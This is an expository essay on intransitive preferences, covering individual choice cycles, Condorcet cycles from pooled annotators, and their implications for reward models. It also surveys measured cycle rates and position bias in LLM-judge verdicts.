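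No participant showed that cycle both times, but 26 of the 100 showed the opposite cycle both times, preferring Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. Birnbaum estimates error rates of 26%, 10% and 12% for the three questions, which would give a participant with transitive preferences at most about a 4% chance of showing this cycle both times. He estimates that 51% of participants truly had these cyclic preferences (confidence interval 40% to 62%). The estimates were 34% and 38% in two other sets and averaged 18% over all 11 sets. He rejects transitivity in eight of the 11.

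This is better evidence of intransitive individuals than Tversky's, since nobody screened the participants. But the model fits the most dramatic set badly. Participants had to rank the three gambles between the two rounds, and the number who showed the reverse cycle fell from 59 to 39. Ranking may have led some people to make their preferences more consistent, whereas the model assumes that preferences stay fixed. The model fits the other two sets well.

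Butler and Pogrebna designed all 11 sets to provoke cycles. Birnbaum notes that earlier true-and-error studies found significant but rarer violations. One study he includes, *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007), tested for the cycles that Tversky's rule predicts. In other experiments with gambles, Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices fitted any version of that rule.

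### What response times add

The true-and-error model is a particular model of noise, so a critic can always propose another. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) try to avoid this problem by using how long people take to choose. They rely on evidence, documented by psychologists for over a century, that people make more errors and take longer when two options are close in value.

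Let $D$ be how strongly a person favours $x$ over $y$ at the moment of choosing. He picks $x$ if $D$ is positive and $y$ if it is negative, and the further $D$ is from zero, the faster he answers. His underlying preference $v(x,y)$ is the average of $D$, and a standard identity writes this average as

$$v(x,y) = \int_0^\infty \big[P(D > s) - P(D < -s)\big]\,ds.$$

Because stronger leanings produce faster answers, $P(D > s)$ is the probability that he chooses $x$ within some deadline, and $P(D < -s)$ is the probability that he chooses $y$ within the same deadline. If he chooses $x$ at least as often as $y$ within every deadline, the expression in brackets is never negative, so he must prefer $x$ or be indifferent. This holds for any noise distribution that averages to zero.

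Suppose someone really prefers $y$ but usually picks $x$ because of many small fluctuations. For the average to favour $y$, his rarer choices of $y$ must come from strong leanings, so they will be quick, and his fastest answers will mostly be $y$. The argument also covers people who switch between rankings, because if every state of mind assigns utilities to the options, the average utility differences still sum to zero around a cycle.

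Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call a cycle revealed if the response times establish every preference in it. They used two existing data sets. In one, 60 people each made 960 choices between gambles with a single prize. The other comes from the brain-imaging experiment that Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter reclassified, in which 30 people each made 200 choices. One participant in the scanner chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%, and the $450 gamble over the $400 one in 60%. This cycle is revealed because the more popular gamble in each pair was ahead at every deadline. Another participant's cycle, with rates of 55%, 80% and 60%, is not revealed because the less popular gamble in the last pair was ahead at some deadlines.

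On average, the method established every preference in 21% of a person's possible loops in the larger data set and 54% in the smaller one. Of these loops, 19% and 14% were cycles. The percentages are sometimes easy to misread as shares of choices, or of all loops, of which revealed cycles make up only around 4% and 6% or 7%. The loops also overlap, so that one odd preference can show up in several. (Regenwetter and colleagues give an extreme example with 102 items, where reversing a single preference in a perfect ranking creates either one cyclic triple or 100, depending on which preference it is.)

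In a 2024 version of the paper, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add a simpler check. If noise causes violations of weak stochastic transitivity, the violations should usually involve at least one slow, difficult choice. But in 54% of the violations in the larger data set, and 90% in the smaller, the participant made every choice involved faster than their own median response time.

The authors overstate their result when they conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noisy choices can explain their data, and that this settles the debate. Their theorem concerns true choice probabilities, which they estimate from 12 or 20 choices per pair. The 60% on the last link of the scanner participant's cycle is 12 choices out of 20, and a fair coin would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. The response-time condition makes such accidents less likely, but doesn't rule them out across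 hundreds of loops. If fast answers really indicate strong preferences, the method does rule out the old explanation that any remaining cycles come from lopsided errors or changing moods.

The direction of the cycles is unsettled too. In the larger data set, the ten most common cycles all involved gambles modelled on Tversky's, with payoffs $1.27 apart, rather than a second set with payoffs at least $3.13 apart. But in the most common cycle, people twice gave up a little money for slightly better odds, then chose the first gamble, with its larger payoff, over the third. This is the opposite of the direction Tversky's rule predicts. In the smaller data set, some of the common cycles do go in the direction he predicted.

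### From gambles to text

None of these experiments used written answers. Tversky's rule may apply to them, since he thought it most appealing when the main attribute is hard to judge, and annotators often cannot check correctness precisely. An annotator might put correctness first but overlook a difference of one small mistake and choose the friendlier answer instead. Suppose answer A is flawless and curt, B has one small mistake and is friendlier, and C has two and is the friendliest. The annotator prefers B to A and C to B, but notices the two mistakes when comparing A with C and prefers A. The same could happen with length instead of friendliness.

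Tversky's second experiment comes closest to this. He had 36 students choose between fictitious college applicants based on percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. But he told them that intellectual ability would matter most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which comes close to giving them the rule for choosing. He also collected only three choices per pair, too few for Regenwetter and colleagues to reanalyse. Reviewing later work, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report frequent violations of transitivity in choices between sound systems, flight plans and software packages, and less robust evidence for medical treatments and potential sexual partners. So cycles also occur outside money gambles, though how often seems to vary a lot with what people are choosing between.

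The spacing of the options is probably the main obstacle to applying these numbers to language models. An experimenter can choose five gambles so that the difference between neighbours is just too small to matter, but the difference between the first and last is large enough to matter. A language model's answers to a prompt will only sometimes be spaced this way. Some may be much more correct than others, and then the annotator doesn't need a tie-breaker.

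The choices of the 18 Illinois students support the same conclusion. The counts that Regenwetter and colleagues publish imply that about 11% of the triples of individual choices were cyclic for the two sets of money gambles, but only 3% for gift certificates for things like sandwiches, paperbacks and films. Choosing by coin flip would make 25% cyclic. The students were much more consistent when they had real likes and dislikes among the prizes than when they were trading cents against small differences in odds. If the same is true of judgments of text, a person's cycles will mostly be among answers they find about equally good.

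Testing this would take repeated judgments by the same person on the same few answers. Memory would probably be a bigger problem than with gambles, because written answers are easier to recognise. The drop from 59 to 39 in Butler and Pogrebna's experiment suggests that how people are asked also matters. If developers have annotators rank several responses at once and then split each ranking into pairs, they will never record a cycle within one ranking, even if the annotator's pairwise choices would have formed one.

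## Whether pooling many annotators creates cycles

Annotators who are each consistent can still produce a cycle when a developer pools their judgments. This is the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Because reward models learn from pooled judgments, the first premise could hold even though the evidence on individuals is mixed. How often such cycles occur with language model responses depends on how annotators disagree, and there is very little data on that.

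### Three annotators and three responses

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each rank three responses to the same prompt.

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Carla | C | A | B |

Anna and Carla prefer A to B, Anna and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Carla prefer C to A. Each preference has a two-thirds majority, so the three responses form a Condorcet cycle. Pooling consistent rankings can't produce a stronger cycle, because the mixture inequalities apply to pooled rankings too. The three win rates therefore add up to at most 2, and the lowest is at most two-thirds.

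There are six ways to rank three responses, so three annotators' rankings can combine in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. A cycle needs a majority of at least two votes for each of its three preferences, or at least six votes in total. Each annotator's ranking can agree with at most two of those preferences, so all three annotators must agree with exactly two, and each must dissent on a different pair. Only Anna's, Ben's and Carla's rankings do this, and three people can hold them in six arrangements. The reverse cycle adds six more. If every ranking is equally likely, which voting theorists call the impartial culture assumption, the probability of a cycle is 12/216, or 5.6%.

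With very many annotators the probability rises to 8.8%. The votes on the three preferences in a loop are negatively correlated, because someone who prefers A to B is less likely than others to prefer B to C. Under the impartial culture each correlation is −1/3. In a large group the three majorities then follow a normal distribution with these correlations, and the probability that all three point the same way around the loop is

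$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{3}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{3} \approx 0.088.$$

Without the correlation, the cycle rate would be 1/4, the same as for coin flips. Consistent annotators with random tastes thus produce about a third as many cycles as annotators who choose at random in every pair.

A second common assumption is that every way of dividing a large population among the six rankings is equally likely. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives the probability of a cycle under this assumption as exactly 1/16 (6.25%). Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, estimated it by simulation at about 6% and concluded that cycles are not rare even with three responses. But neither assumption allows one response to be better than another on average, and answers to a prompt usually do differ in this way.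 Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman argued in 2003 that the impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles.

### What kind of disagreement produces a cycle

A modest amount of agreement is enough to break the cycle. Suppose some annotators divide equally among Anna's, Ben's and Carla's rankings, and all the others share Anna's, which puts A first and C last. C beats A only if most annotators rank like Ben or Carla, which requires the evenly divided group to be more than three-quarters of the population. So the cycle disappears if the others make up at least a quarter.

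The disagreement also has to involve more than one dimension. Suppose the responses differ only in length, and each annotator likes a response less the further it is from their ideal length. Then nobody ranks the middle response, B, last, so the only ranking that puts A above B is ABC, and the only one that puts C above B is CBA. A cycle needs a majority for either A over B or C over B, so more than half of the annotators would have to share one of these two rankings. The majority would then follow that ranking on every pair, so there can be no cycle. The economist Duncan Black established the general version of this result in the 1940s.

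Pooled preferences can form a cycle only if annotators disagree about which qualities matter most. One group might put correctness first, another brevity and a third warmth. The responses must also rank in a rotating order on these qualities, such as A, B, C for correctness, B, C, A for brevity and C, A, B for warmth. This is plausible for a request for advice, and much less so for an arithmetic question.

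Noise in the annotators' choices also weakens the cycle. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla stand for three equally large groups, and each person picks the response they rank higher 73% of the time when the two are one place apart and 88% of the time when they are two places apart, which are the Bradley-Terry rates for rewards one point apart. Anna's and Carla's groups then prefer A to B 73% of the time, but Ben's group does so only 12% of the time. Pooled together, the annotators prefer A to B 52.7% of the time, and the rate is the same for the other two pairs in the cycle. The cycle remains, but it takes more than 1,300 votes on each pair to distinguish it reliably from an even split.

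The cycle can reverse even if nobody's ranking changes. Suppose each person notices only the difference between their favourite and their least favourite, and flips a coin on the other two pairs. Ben's group always picks B over A, and the other two groups split evenly on that pair, so B beats A two-thirds of the time. By the same reasoning A beats C and C beats B, so all three majorities are reversed. Munos and colleagues use a population with these same votes to illustrate diverse preferences. A pairwise majority counts how many people favour a response, not how much they care, so the direction of a pooled cycle may depend more on which differences people notice than on what they want.

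### What happens as responses are added

A language model can give far more responses to a prompt than an election usually has candidates, so Liu and colleagues ask how the majority preferences of $m$ annotators change as the number of responses, $n$, grows.

They say a reward captures the preferences if, whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the reward is higher for the preferred response. It doesn't have to predict the size of the majority. They prove that, if no pair is tied, such a reward exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. Without cycles or ties, the majorities rank the responses from best to worst, and the reward can be set by position in the ranking, with higher positions getting higher rewards. It is enough to check triples, because without ties any cycle of more than three responses contains a cycle of three. For example, if A beats B, B beats C, C beats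 D and D beats A, then either C beats A, which closes the loop ABC, or A beats C, which closes the loop ACD.

Their result on the probability of a cycle says that, for any number of annotators from three up and with all rankings equally likely,

$$\Pr(\text{some Condorcet cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. It's easy to see why the probability approaches one so quickly. Divide 30 responses into ten separate groups of three. Under the impartial culture the annotators' rankings within one group are independent of their rankings within another, so with three annotators each group has a separate 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. The chance that at least one does is 44%. The true probability is much higher, because 30 responses contain 4,060 triples, of which about 226 will be cyclic on average.

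The probability that some response beats all the others falls towards zero. Up to logarithmic factors, it shrinks like

$$n^{\,1 - m/\lceil m/2 \rceil},$$

where $\lceil m/2 \rceil$ is half the number of annotators, rounded up. With three annotators this is $n^{-1/2}$, so four times as many responses roughly halve the chance of a Condorcet winner. With five it is $n^{-2/3}$, and the exponent approaches −1 for large odd panels. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, had already found the rate for odd numbers of annotators under the impartial culture. Liu and colleagues' main technical advance is to prove it when some responses are better than others.

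This matters for fine-tuning because they also prove that, without ties, the unpenalized Nash policy always gives the same response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. They infer that the Nash policy will almost always be mixed, and that reward models will almost always fail to capture human preferences.

### Small panels and large populations

Liu and colleagues' theorems are correct, but what they imply about human preferences depends on what the annotators represent. To let some responses be better than others, Liu and colleagues use what they call the Luce model, which gives each response $i$ a positive weight $\lambda_i$. Each annotator ranks the responses by drawing a favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then drawing a second from the rest in the same way, and so on until every response is ranked. Every annotator uses the same weights.

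Liu and colleagues also give an equivalent description, in which each response runs a race. Its finishing time is random, with an exponential distribution of rate $\lambda_i$, and the annotator ranks the responses in the order in which they finish. By a standard property of exponential times, the probability that $i$ finishes before $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j} = \sigma(\log \lambda_i - \log \lambda_j).$$

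This is the Bradley-Terry model with rewards $\log \lambda_i$. (Liu and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing their model with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer rankings, but the two models have the same formula.) So the population they assume has no cycles, and one reward per response reproduces every preference probability exactly.

The cycles in their theorem come from drawing a fixed number of annotators from this population and treating the panel's majority preference as the one to represent. The cycles are real for that panel, but a different panel would have different ones. Suppose the weights imply that people prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60%, and A to C 69%. The table compares the probability of a cycle in this case with its probability under the two assumptions that treat all responses alike.

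| How annotators get their rankings | 3 annotators | 25 annotators | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six rankings equally likely | 5.6% | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| All divisions of the group equally likely | 3.6% | 6.1% | 6.25% |
| Luce model with unequal weights | 4.2% | about 1% | 0% |

With 101 annotators the last row is already below 0.01%. If the weights are equal, the Luce model is the impartial culture, and cycles don't become rarer as annotators are added. But the majorities shrink toward 50%, which is the true win rate for every pair, and with 10,000 annotators a typical majority is only about half a percentage point away. A constant reward matches these true win rates exactly.

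The same reasoning applies to the disappearing Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues call it surprising that the probability of a Condorcet winner existing goes to zero even if one option has a much larger weight than the rest, and their simulations include such a favourite. Suppose the favourite has ten times the weight of each of its 100 rivals, so that people prefer it to any given rival 91% of the time. In a panel of three, a given rival beats it with probability 2.3%, so the favourite loses to 2.3 of the 100 rivals on average. In a panel of 25, that probability is below one in ten million. The favourite fails to be a Condorcet winner because the panel is too small to reliably reflect people's preference for it.

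Developers normally collect one vote per pair from a large pool of annotators, not several votes from a small panel, and the network learns from votes on many prompts. They are therefore trying to learn the preference probability across the whole population, not a panel's majority.

Liu and colleagues allow for some diversity by extending the result to groups in which fewer than half of the annotators have arbitrary rankings. They leave open what happens when the number of annotators grows along with the number of responses. This matters because adding responses whose weights lie in a fixed range packs the weights closer together, so it takes more annotators to tell neighbouring responses apart. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that annotators usually rank only a few responses and that training stops before the policy converges.

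Cycles could still occur in a whole population. If different groups of people have different weights, the pooled preferences need not fit the Bradley-Terry model, and Anna's, Ben's and Carla's groups would produce a cycle however many people voted. The theorem doesn't address whether real annotators divide in this way, which is an empirical question.

### Where the cycles are

A cycle has less effect on training if it involves only inferior responses. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, in which A beats B 51% of the time, B beats C 51% of the time and C beats A 54% of the time. The fourth response, D, beats A, B and C 53%, 52% and 51% of the time. No reward can reproduce all of these majorities, but D is the Condorcet winner, so the Nash policy always gives D.

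More generally, they show that without ties the responses divide into tiers in exactly one way. Each tier is either a single response or a group connected by a cycle, and every response in a higher tier beats every response in a lower one. The Nash policy uses only responses from the top tier. The useful statistic for preference fine-tuning is therefore how often the top tier has more than one response, and a count of cyclic triples doesn't provide it. (Authors use the term "Condorcet paradox" for both the absence of a winner and the presence of a cycle. With three responses and no ties these are the same thing, but with four they are not.)

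Liu and colleagues expect that, with a fixed number of annotators, nearly all responses end up in one large tier as more responses are added. Under their assumptions, then, cycles reach the top. But the top responses in a long list will also be nearly equal, and near-ties make cycles more likely. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) considers elections under the impartial culture in which every pairwise vote is almost tied. The probability of the paradox then rises to its worst possible value. With three options this is 25%, the rate for coin flips, because knowing that the margins are tiny removes the influence of the correlation between them. Cycles are therefore most common where majorities are thinnest and people as a group lose least from a wrong choice.

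### Evidence from elections

Elections provide the most data on how real people's rankings combine. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found that 86% of the elections in its datasets have a strict winner, a candidate who beats every other in head-to-head votes. Another 8% have a candidate who ties with at least one rival but loses to none. In the remaining 6%, every candidate loses to someone, which implies a cycle. Rankings of cities are the extreme case, with a strict winner in only 37%, an unbeaten candidate with ties in 28%, and neither in 35%. The paper also mentions an earlier study in which 6.7% of the elections in one dataset had no strict winner, compared with less than 0.3% in each of the others.

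These percentages depend on what people count as an election, since the collection includes sports results from Formula 1 and the Tour de France. *Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland* (2023) checks 1,079 actual elections, most of which fill several seats, for a Condorcet committee. This is a group of candidates as large as the number of seats, each of whom beats everyone outside the group. Only 18 elections (1.7%) had none. That isn't the share of elections with cycles, because a Condorcet committee can exist even when there is a cycle among its members or among the other candidates. The paper notes that paradoxes tend to occur in especially close elections.

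Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 article by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard that documents a cycle in a large electorate. But the election data suggest that when ordinary voters rank a modest number of candidates, at least one candidate usually beats or ties each of the others. Cycles could be more or less common among a language model's responses. Annotators probably agree more about which answer to a factual question is best than voters do about politicians, which would make cycles rarer. But answers can vary in accuracy, length, tone and format all at once, whereas parties often line up from left to right, which discourages cycles.

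### Evidence from human judgments of model outputs

To reveal a pooled cycle among responses, a dataset needs at least three responses to the same prompt and judgments from several people on every pair of them. The format must also allow cycles. Each rater can give a complete ranking, since the pooled majorities can still be cyclic, but keeping only an average score for each response removes any cycles.

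The best-known public datasets miss at least one of these requirements. Chatbot Arena's visitors see only two answers to each prompt, so its millions of votes can't show a cycle among the answers to any one prompt. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) combines Arena conversations with two other sources, giving 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions. More than nine in ten of these preferences must come from SHP-2, a collection of comments from Reddit and Stack Exchange, because the other two sources are far too small. SHP-2 records a preference for one comment over another if it has a higher score despite having been posted later. Preferences based on numerical scores can't form a cycle, even if the voters' own preferences did. The paper reports rates of intransitivity for language models acting as judges, but not for people.

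*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes what it calls a cyclic preference dataset, but the dataset does not show how often annotators who judge overall quality produce cycles. It was built from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses that a language model rated separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The paper searched this collection for triples that form a cycle if the criterion changes between pairs, so that A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness and C beats A on honesty. The resulting sets of 216 to 363 examples are useful for checking whether a model can learn a cycle.

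*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes "the absence of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences". That still fairly describes the evidence on responses. None of the papers that use Condorcet cycles to argue for the Nash objective gives a published rate of such cycles among human judgments of several responses to the same prompt.

Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes to measure annotators' reliability by asking them to judge all three pairs in a triple and checking for cycles. The chance baseline is six transitive patterns in eight if annotators must pick a winner, but only 13 in 27 if they may also call a tie. Amidei thinks this may explain why a 2017 study by Hui and Berberich found strict preferences to be transitive across annotators but preferences with ties not to be. He also suggests saving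 money by not asking annotators to compare A with C if they have already preferred A to B and B to C. A dataset built this way could never show a cycle in one annotator's choices, and the inferred choices would count as votes when a developer pooled annotators.

The strongest large-scale evidence concerns models rather than individual responses. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose et al., 2026) reports clear violations of the Bradley-Terry model in 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models. Votes between two versions of the same model are as lopsided as if the gap between their scores were 37% larger. For two sizes of the same generation, the figure is 26%. Llama 3 70B, for example, beats Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models imply 60.3%. The likely reason is that similar models differ in only a few respects, so a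 small advantage is easier to notice. A smaller set of 2025 votes on newer models points the same way.

But this kind of violation doesn't create cycles. Bakshi and colleagues' model multiplies the difference between two chatbots' scores by a positive number that depends on how closely related the chatbots are. This changes the size of a majority but never its direction, so the chatbot with the higher score always wins. The correction also barely changes the leaderboard. For unrelated chatbots, the log-odds of head-to-head votes match those implied by shared opponents almost one for one (a slope of 0.99). Individual pairs may still deviate from this trend, and the votes do vary more than the Bradley-Terry model allows. However, Bakshi and colleagues found that models that can represent cycles "gain almost nothing out of sample", meaning that they hardly improve predictions of votes they were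 not fitted to. If strong cycles among chatbots were common, more than a million votes should have been enough for such models to detect some of them.

This is decent evidence against frequent cycles among chatbots, but a reward model scores a response to a particular prompt. Bakshi and colleagues also make this distinction. A win rate between two chatbots averages over thousands of prompts, so cycles on individual prompts that run in different directions would cancel out. Policies can also form a cycle when the responses don't, as with the nontransitive dice. So we can't infer from the Arena votes how often cycles occur on individual prompts.

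Measuring how often cycles occur would be affordable. Five responses to a prompt make ten pairs, so collecting 100 votes on each pair for 100 prompts would take 100,000 judgments, fewer than the 135,634 votes in Arena's 2025 release. That would be enough to detect nearly every cycle as strong as Anna's, Ben's and Carla's, but not the cycles with 53% majorities that noisier annotators would produce. It would also show how often the best response is part of the cycle.

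## Measured cycles in the verdicts of LLM judges

Comparing every pair of responses to a prompt is expensive with human raters and cheap with language models, so direct measurements of cycles among responses come almost entirely from LLM judges. Their verdicts also matter in their own right, because many developers now train on them instead of human preferences and several benchmarks use them to rank models. For instance, the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues needs a judge to compare new samples at every training step, which would be hard to do with human raters.

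In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max picked the same answer as the majority of human annotators 68.9% of the time, which is close to the 65.7% agreement rate they cite among annotators. But a judge could match people on most pairs and still have cycles that no person shares. Training on its verdicts would put those cycles into the objective even though they aren't evidence about human preferences, so the source of a judge's cycles matters as much as their number.

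### Cycles among answers to AlpacaEval prompts

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges to compare answers from 20 language models to the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that covers tasks such as finding information and writing code. For each pair of answers, they recorded the probability that the judge gave to each answer being better, rather than only its choice. They asked about every pair in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the four results.

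Their cycle rate is the share of prompts on which a judge's three verdicts about three models' answers are inconsistent. They treat an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, which makes the measure much broader than a count of cycles. Each verdict can be a win, a tie or a loss, so three verdicts have 27 possible combinations. Fourteen of these count as inconsistent, but only two are cycles. The other 12 each include at least one tie, as when the judge prefers A to B but ties both with C.

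Xu and colleagues also measure how far the verdicts are from the Bradley-Terry model, which they call soft non-transitivity deviation. They take the win rates for two of the pairs and predict the third,

$$\hat p_{AB} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_{AC}}{1-p_{AC}} - \log\frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}}\right),$$

then compare the prediction with the observed $p_{AB}$ using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same. The score is the average over the three pairs. If a judge strongly prefers A to B and B to C, a verdict of 49% for A over C and one of 0% both count as violations, but the soft deviation is much larger for the 0%.

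The table gives the cycle rates for four triples of models, with and without the rule for ties.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B (far apart) | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two close) | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
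| Yi 34B, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B (first two close) | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (all close) | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

Both judges have strict-cycle rates below 3%, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates with ties are close to 25%, but that baseline covers only strict cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo mostly picks an answer by its position, so averaging the two orders leaves most of its verdicts near 0.5. A judge that tied nine pairs in ten and decided the rest at random would violate transitivity on about 26% of prompts, nearly always because one pair was decided and the other two were tied.

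Without the rule for ties, the small leanings that remain after averaging decide each pair. Xu and colleagues suspect that these leanings come from other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers. Ranking answers by length is transitive, so a poor judge can still have almost no cycles.

GPT-4-Turbo produced strict cycles on two of the 805 prompts when the three models were far apart in quality and on 23 when they were close. Its soft deviation also rose, from 0.112 to 0.143. Xu and colleagues repeated the calculation for all 6,840 ordered triples of the 20 models, and both measures peaked where the models had nearly the same win rates on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. GPT-3.5-Turbo's soft deviation stayed at about 0.26 however close the models were. Xu and colleagues' soft deviation averages over individual calls to the judge, so it may still include position bias that cancels out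 in the averaged verdicts.

### How the order of answers produces cycles

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Suppose answers A, B and C have quality scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the judge adds 1.5 to the score of whichever it sees first. If the prompt always lists the answers alphabetically, A beats B by 1.5 to 1, B beats C by 2.5 to 2, and C beats A by 2 to 1.5. This is Tversky's rule with position as the tie-breaker, because the judge picks the first answer unless the second scores more than 1.5 points higher on quality.

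When the judge sees each pair in both orders, A and B split their two comparisons, as do B and C, and C beats A both times. If splits count as ties, this still violates transitivity but is no longer a cycle. If the judge instead gives probabilities that depend smoothly on the score difference, the average over the two orders still increases with that difference, which recovers the correct ranking of C, B and A. A judge that always picks the first answer would produce cycles in 25% of triples if the order were random for each pair, and only ties if it saw both orders.

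Xu and colleagues looked for this effect by separating out the prompts on which all three verdicts stayed on the same side of 0.5 when the answers swapped places. GPT-3.5-Turbo failed this check on more than 96% of prompts. When judging the three models closest in quality, GPT-4-Turbo produced strict cycles on 1 of the 217 prompts where it passed the check (0.5%) and on 22 of the 588 where it failed (3.7%).

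They conclude that position bias is an important cause of the cycles and attribute the rest to the judge's reasoning, which may weigh similar answers by criteria that work like rock-paper-scissors. One cycle in 217 prompts for this triple of models is weak support for that explanation. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of position, because a verdict is most likely to change with the order when two answers are nearly equal, and nearly equal answers produce cycles under any kind of noise. Still, averaging the verdicts from both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44% compared with showing each pair in one random order.

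Asking the judge to reason before deciding made its verdicts less dependent on order but more cyclic. For the same three models, the number of prompts that passed the swapping check rose from 217 to 301, while strict cycles rose from 23 to 47. One possible reason is that writing out its reasoning leads the judge to a confident verdict on pairs that are too close to call. When the reasoning judge could also declare a tie, violations rose to 92 even without the 0.475 to 0.525 rule. Giving the plain judge a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each prompt, which should have made its criteria more uniform, left the number of strict cycles at 23.

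To compare whole models, Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the prompts and found no cycles among the 1,140 triples that the 20 models form. When they instead kept a single verdict per pair in a random order, Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B. That cycle is a measurement artifact, since it does not appear in the fuller data from the same judge.

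Milder violations remained. GPT-4-Turbo's answers won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% against Claude 3 Opus's. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo's would win 68% against Claude 3 Opus's, but the judge preferred them 72% of the time. Because of such differences, a ranking by win rate against one fixed opponent depends on the opponent. Only 20% of the 20 models kept the same rank regardless of which one served as the opponent. Xu and colleagues instead compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results, which raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 82.1% to 86.3%. At least for ranking models, then, a scalar score was good enough once every pair had been compared.

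### Cycles among summaries and long answers

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) counted strict cycles among summaries. They used summaries by eight systems for each of 30 documents from SummEval, a dataset of machine-written summaries with human ratings. Four judges (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Mistral Small 3.1) compared all 28 pairs per document three times each on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

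Between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cyclic, depending on the judge and the criterion, but between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one cycle. Gupta and Kumar argue that the low averages obscure widespread inconsistency. However, much of the contrast arises because each document has many triples. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so a rate of 0.8% means about 0.45 cycles per document. If these cycles were scattered at random, 36% of documents would have at least one, and the observed share for Llama on coherence was 33%.

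Some documents produced unusually many cycles. On the document where Mistral's coherence verdicts were most cyclic, 17 of the 56 triples of systems formed cycles. Coin flips would average 14, and the maximum for eight systems is 20. Mistral also had the most cycles on coherence overall, and its ranking of the eight systems barely agreed with the human ranking (a Kendall correlation of 0.07, against 0.57 to 0.71 for the other judges).

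These judges considered one named criterion at a time, which leaves less room for competing criteria to create cycles. A judge assessing only fluency has no reason to trade it off against accuracy, although fluency can itself have several aspects. Averaged over the four judges, fluency had the highest cycle rate (2.9%, against about 2.1% for each of the other criteria). Gupta and Kumar observe that nearly all of SummEval's machine summaries are fluent, so a judge has few differences on which to base a preference. They conclude that the criterion affects reliability more than the choice of judge does. The opposite seems true for cycles, since the average rate varied more between judges, from 1.6% for Llama to 3.5% for Mistral, than between criteria.

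Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair the coherence rankings by finding the smallest set of verdicts whose reversal would remove every cycle. Compared with counting wins, this moved one judge's ranking closer to the human ranking and another's further away, and made no difference for the other two. Each change involved a single pair of systems. They infer that the cycles are sparse noise rather than a systematic bias in one direction.

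Gupta and Kumar do not report swapping the order of the summaries, so the order could have raised or lowered the cycle rates. The example with the bonus of 1.5 shows how a fixed order can create cycles. A fixed order can also hide them. If the systems always appear in the same sequence, a judge that always picks the first summary will rank them in that sequence, with no cycles.

Jahan and colleagues found higher rates for long answers to questions. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 Scout in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 15.3%. These rates exclude triples they call not testable, in which the first two verdicts already rule out a cycle. For example, if the judge prefers B to both A and C, no verdict on A and C can complete a cycle. In the remaining triples, the first two verdicts form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, and a coin flip between A and C would complete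 a cycle half the time. The chance rate is therefore 50%, compared with 25% when all triples are counted.

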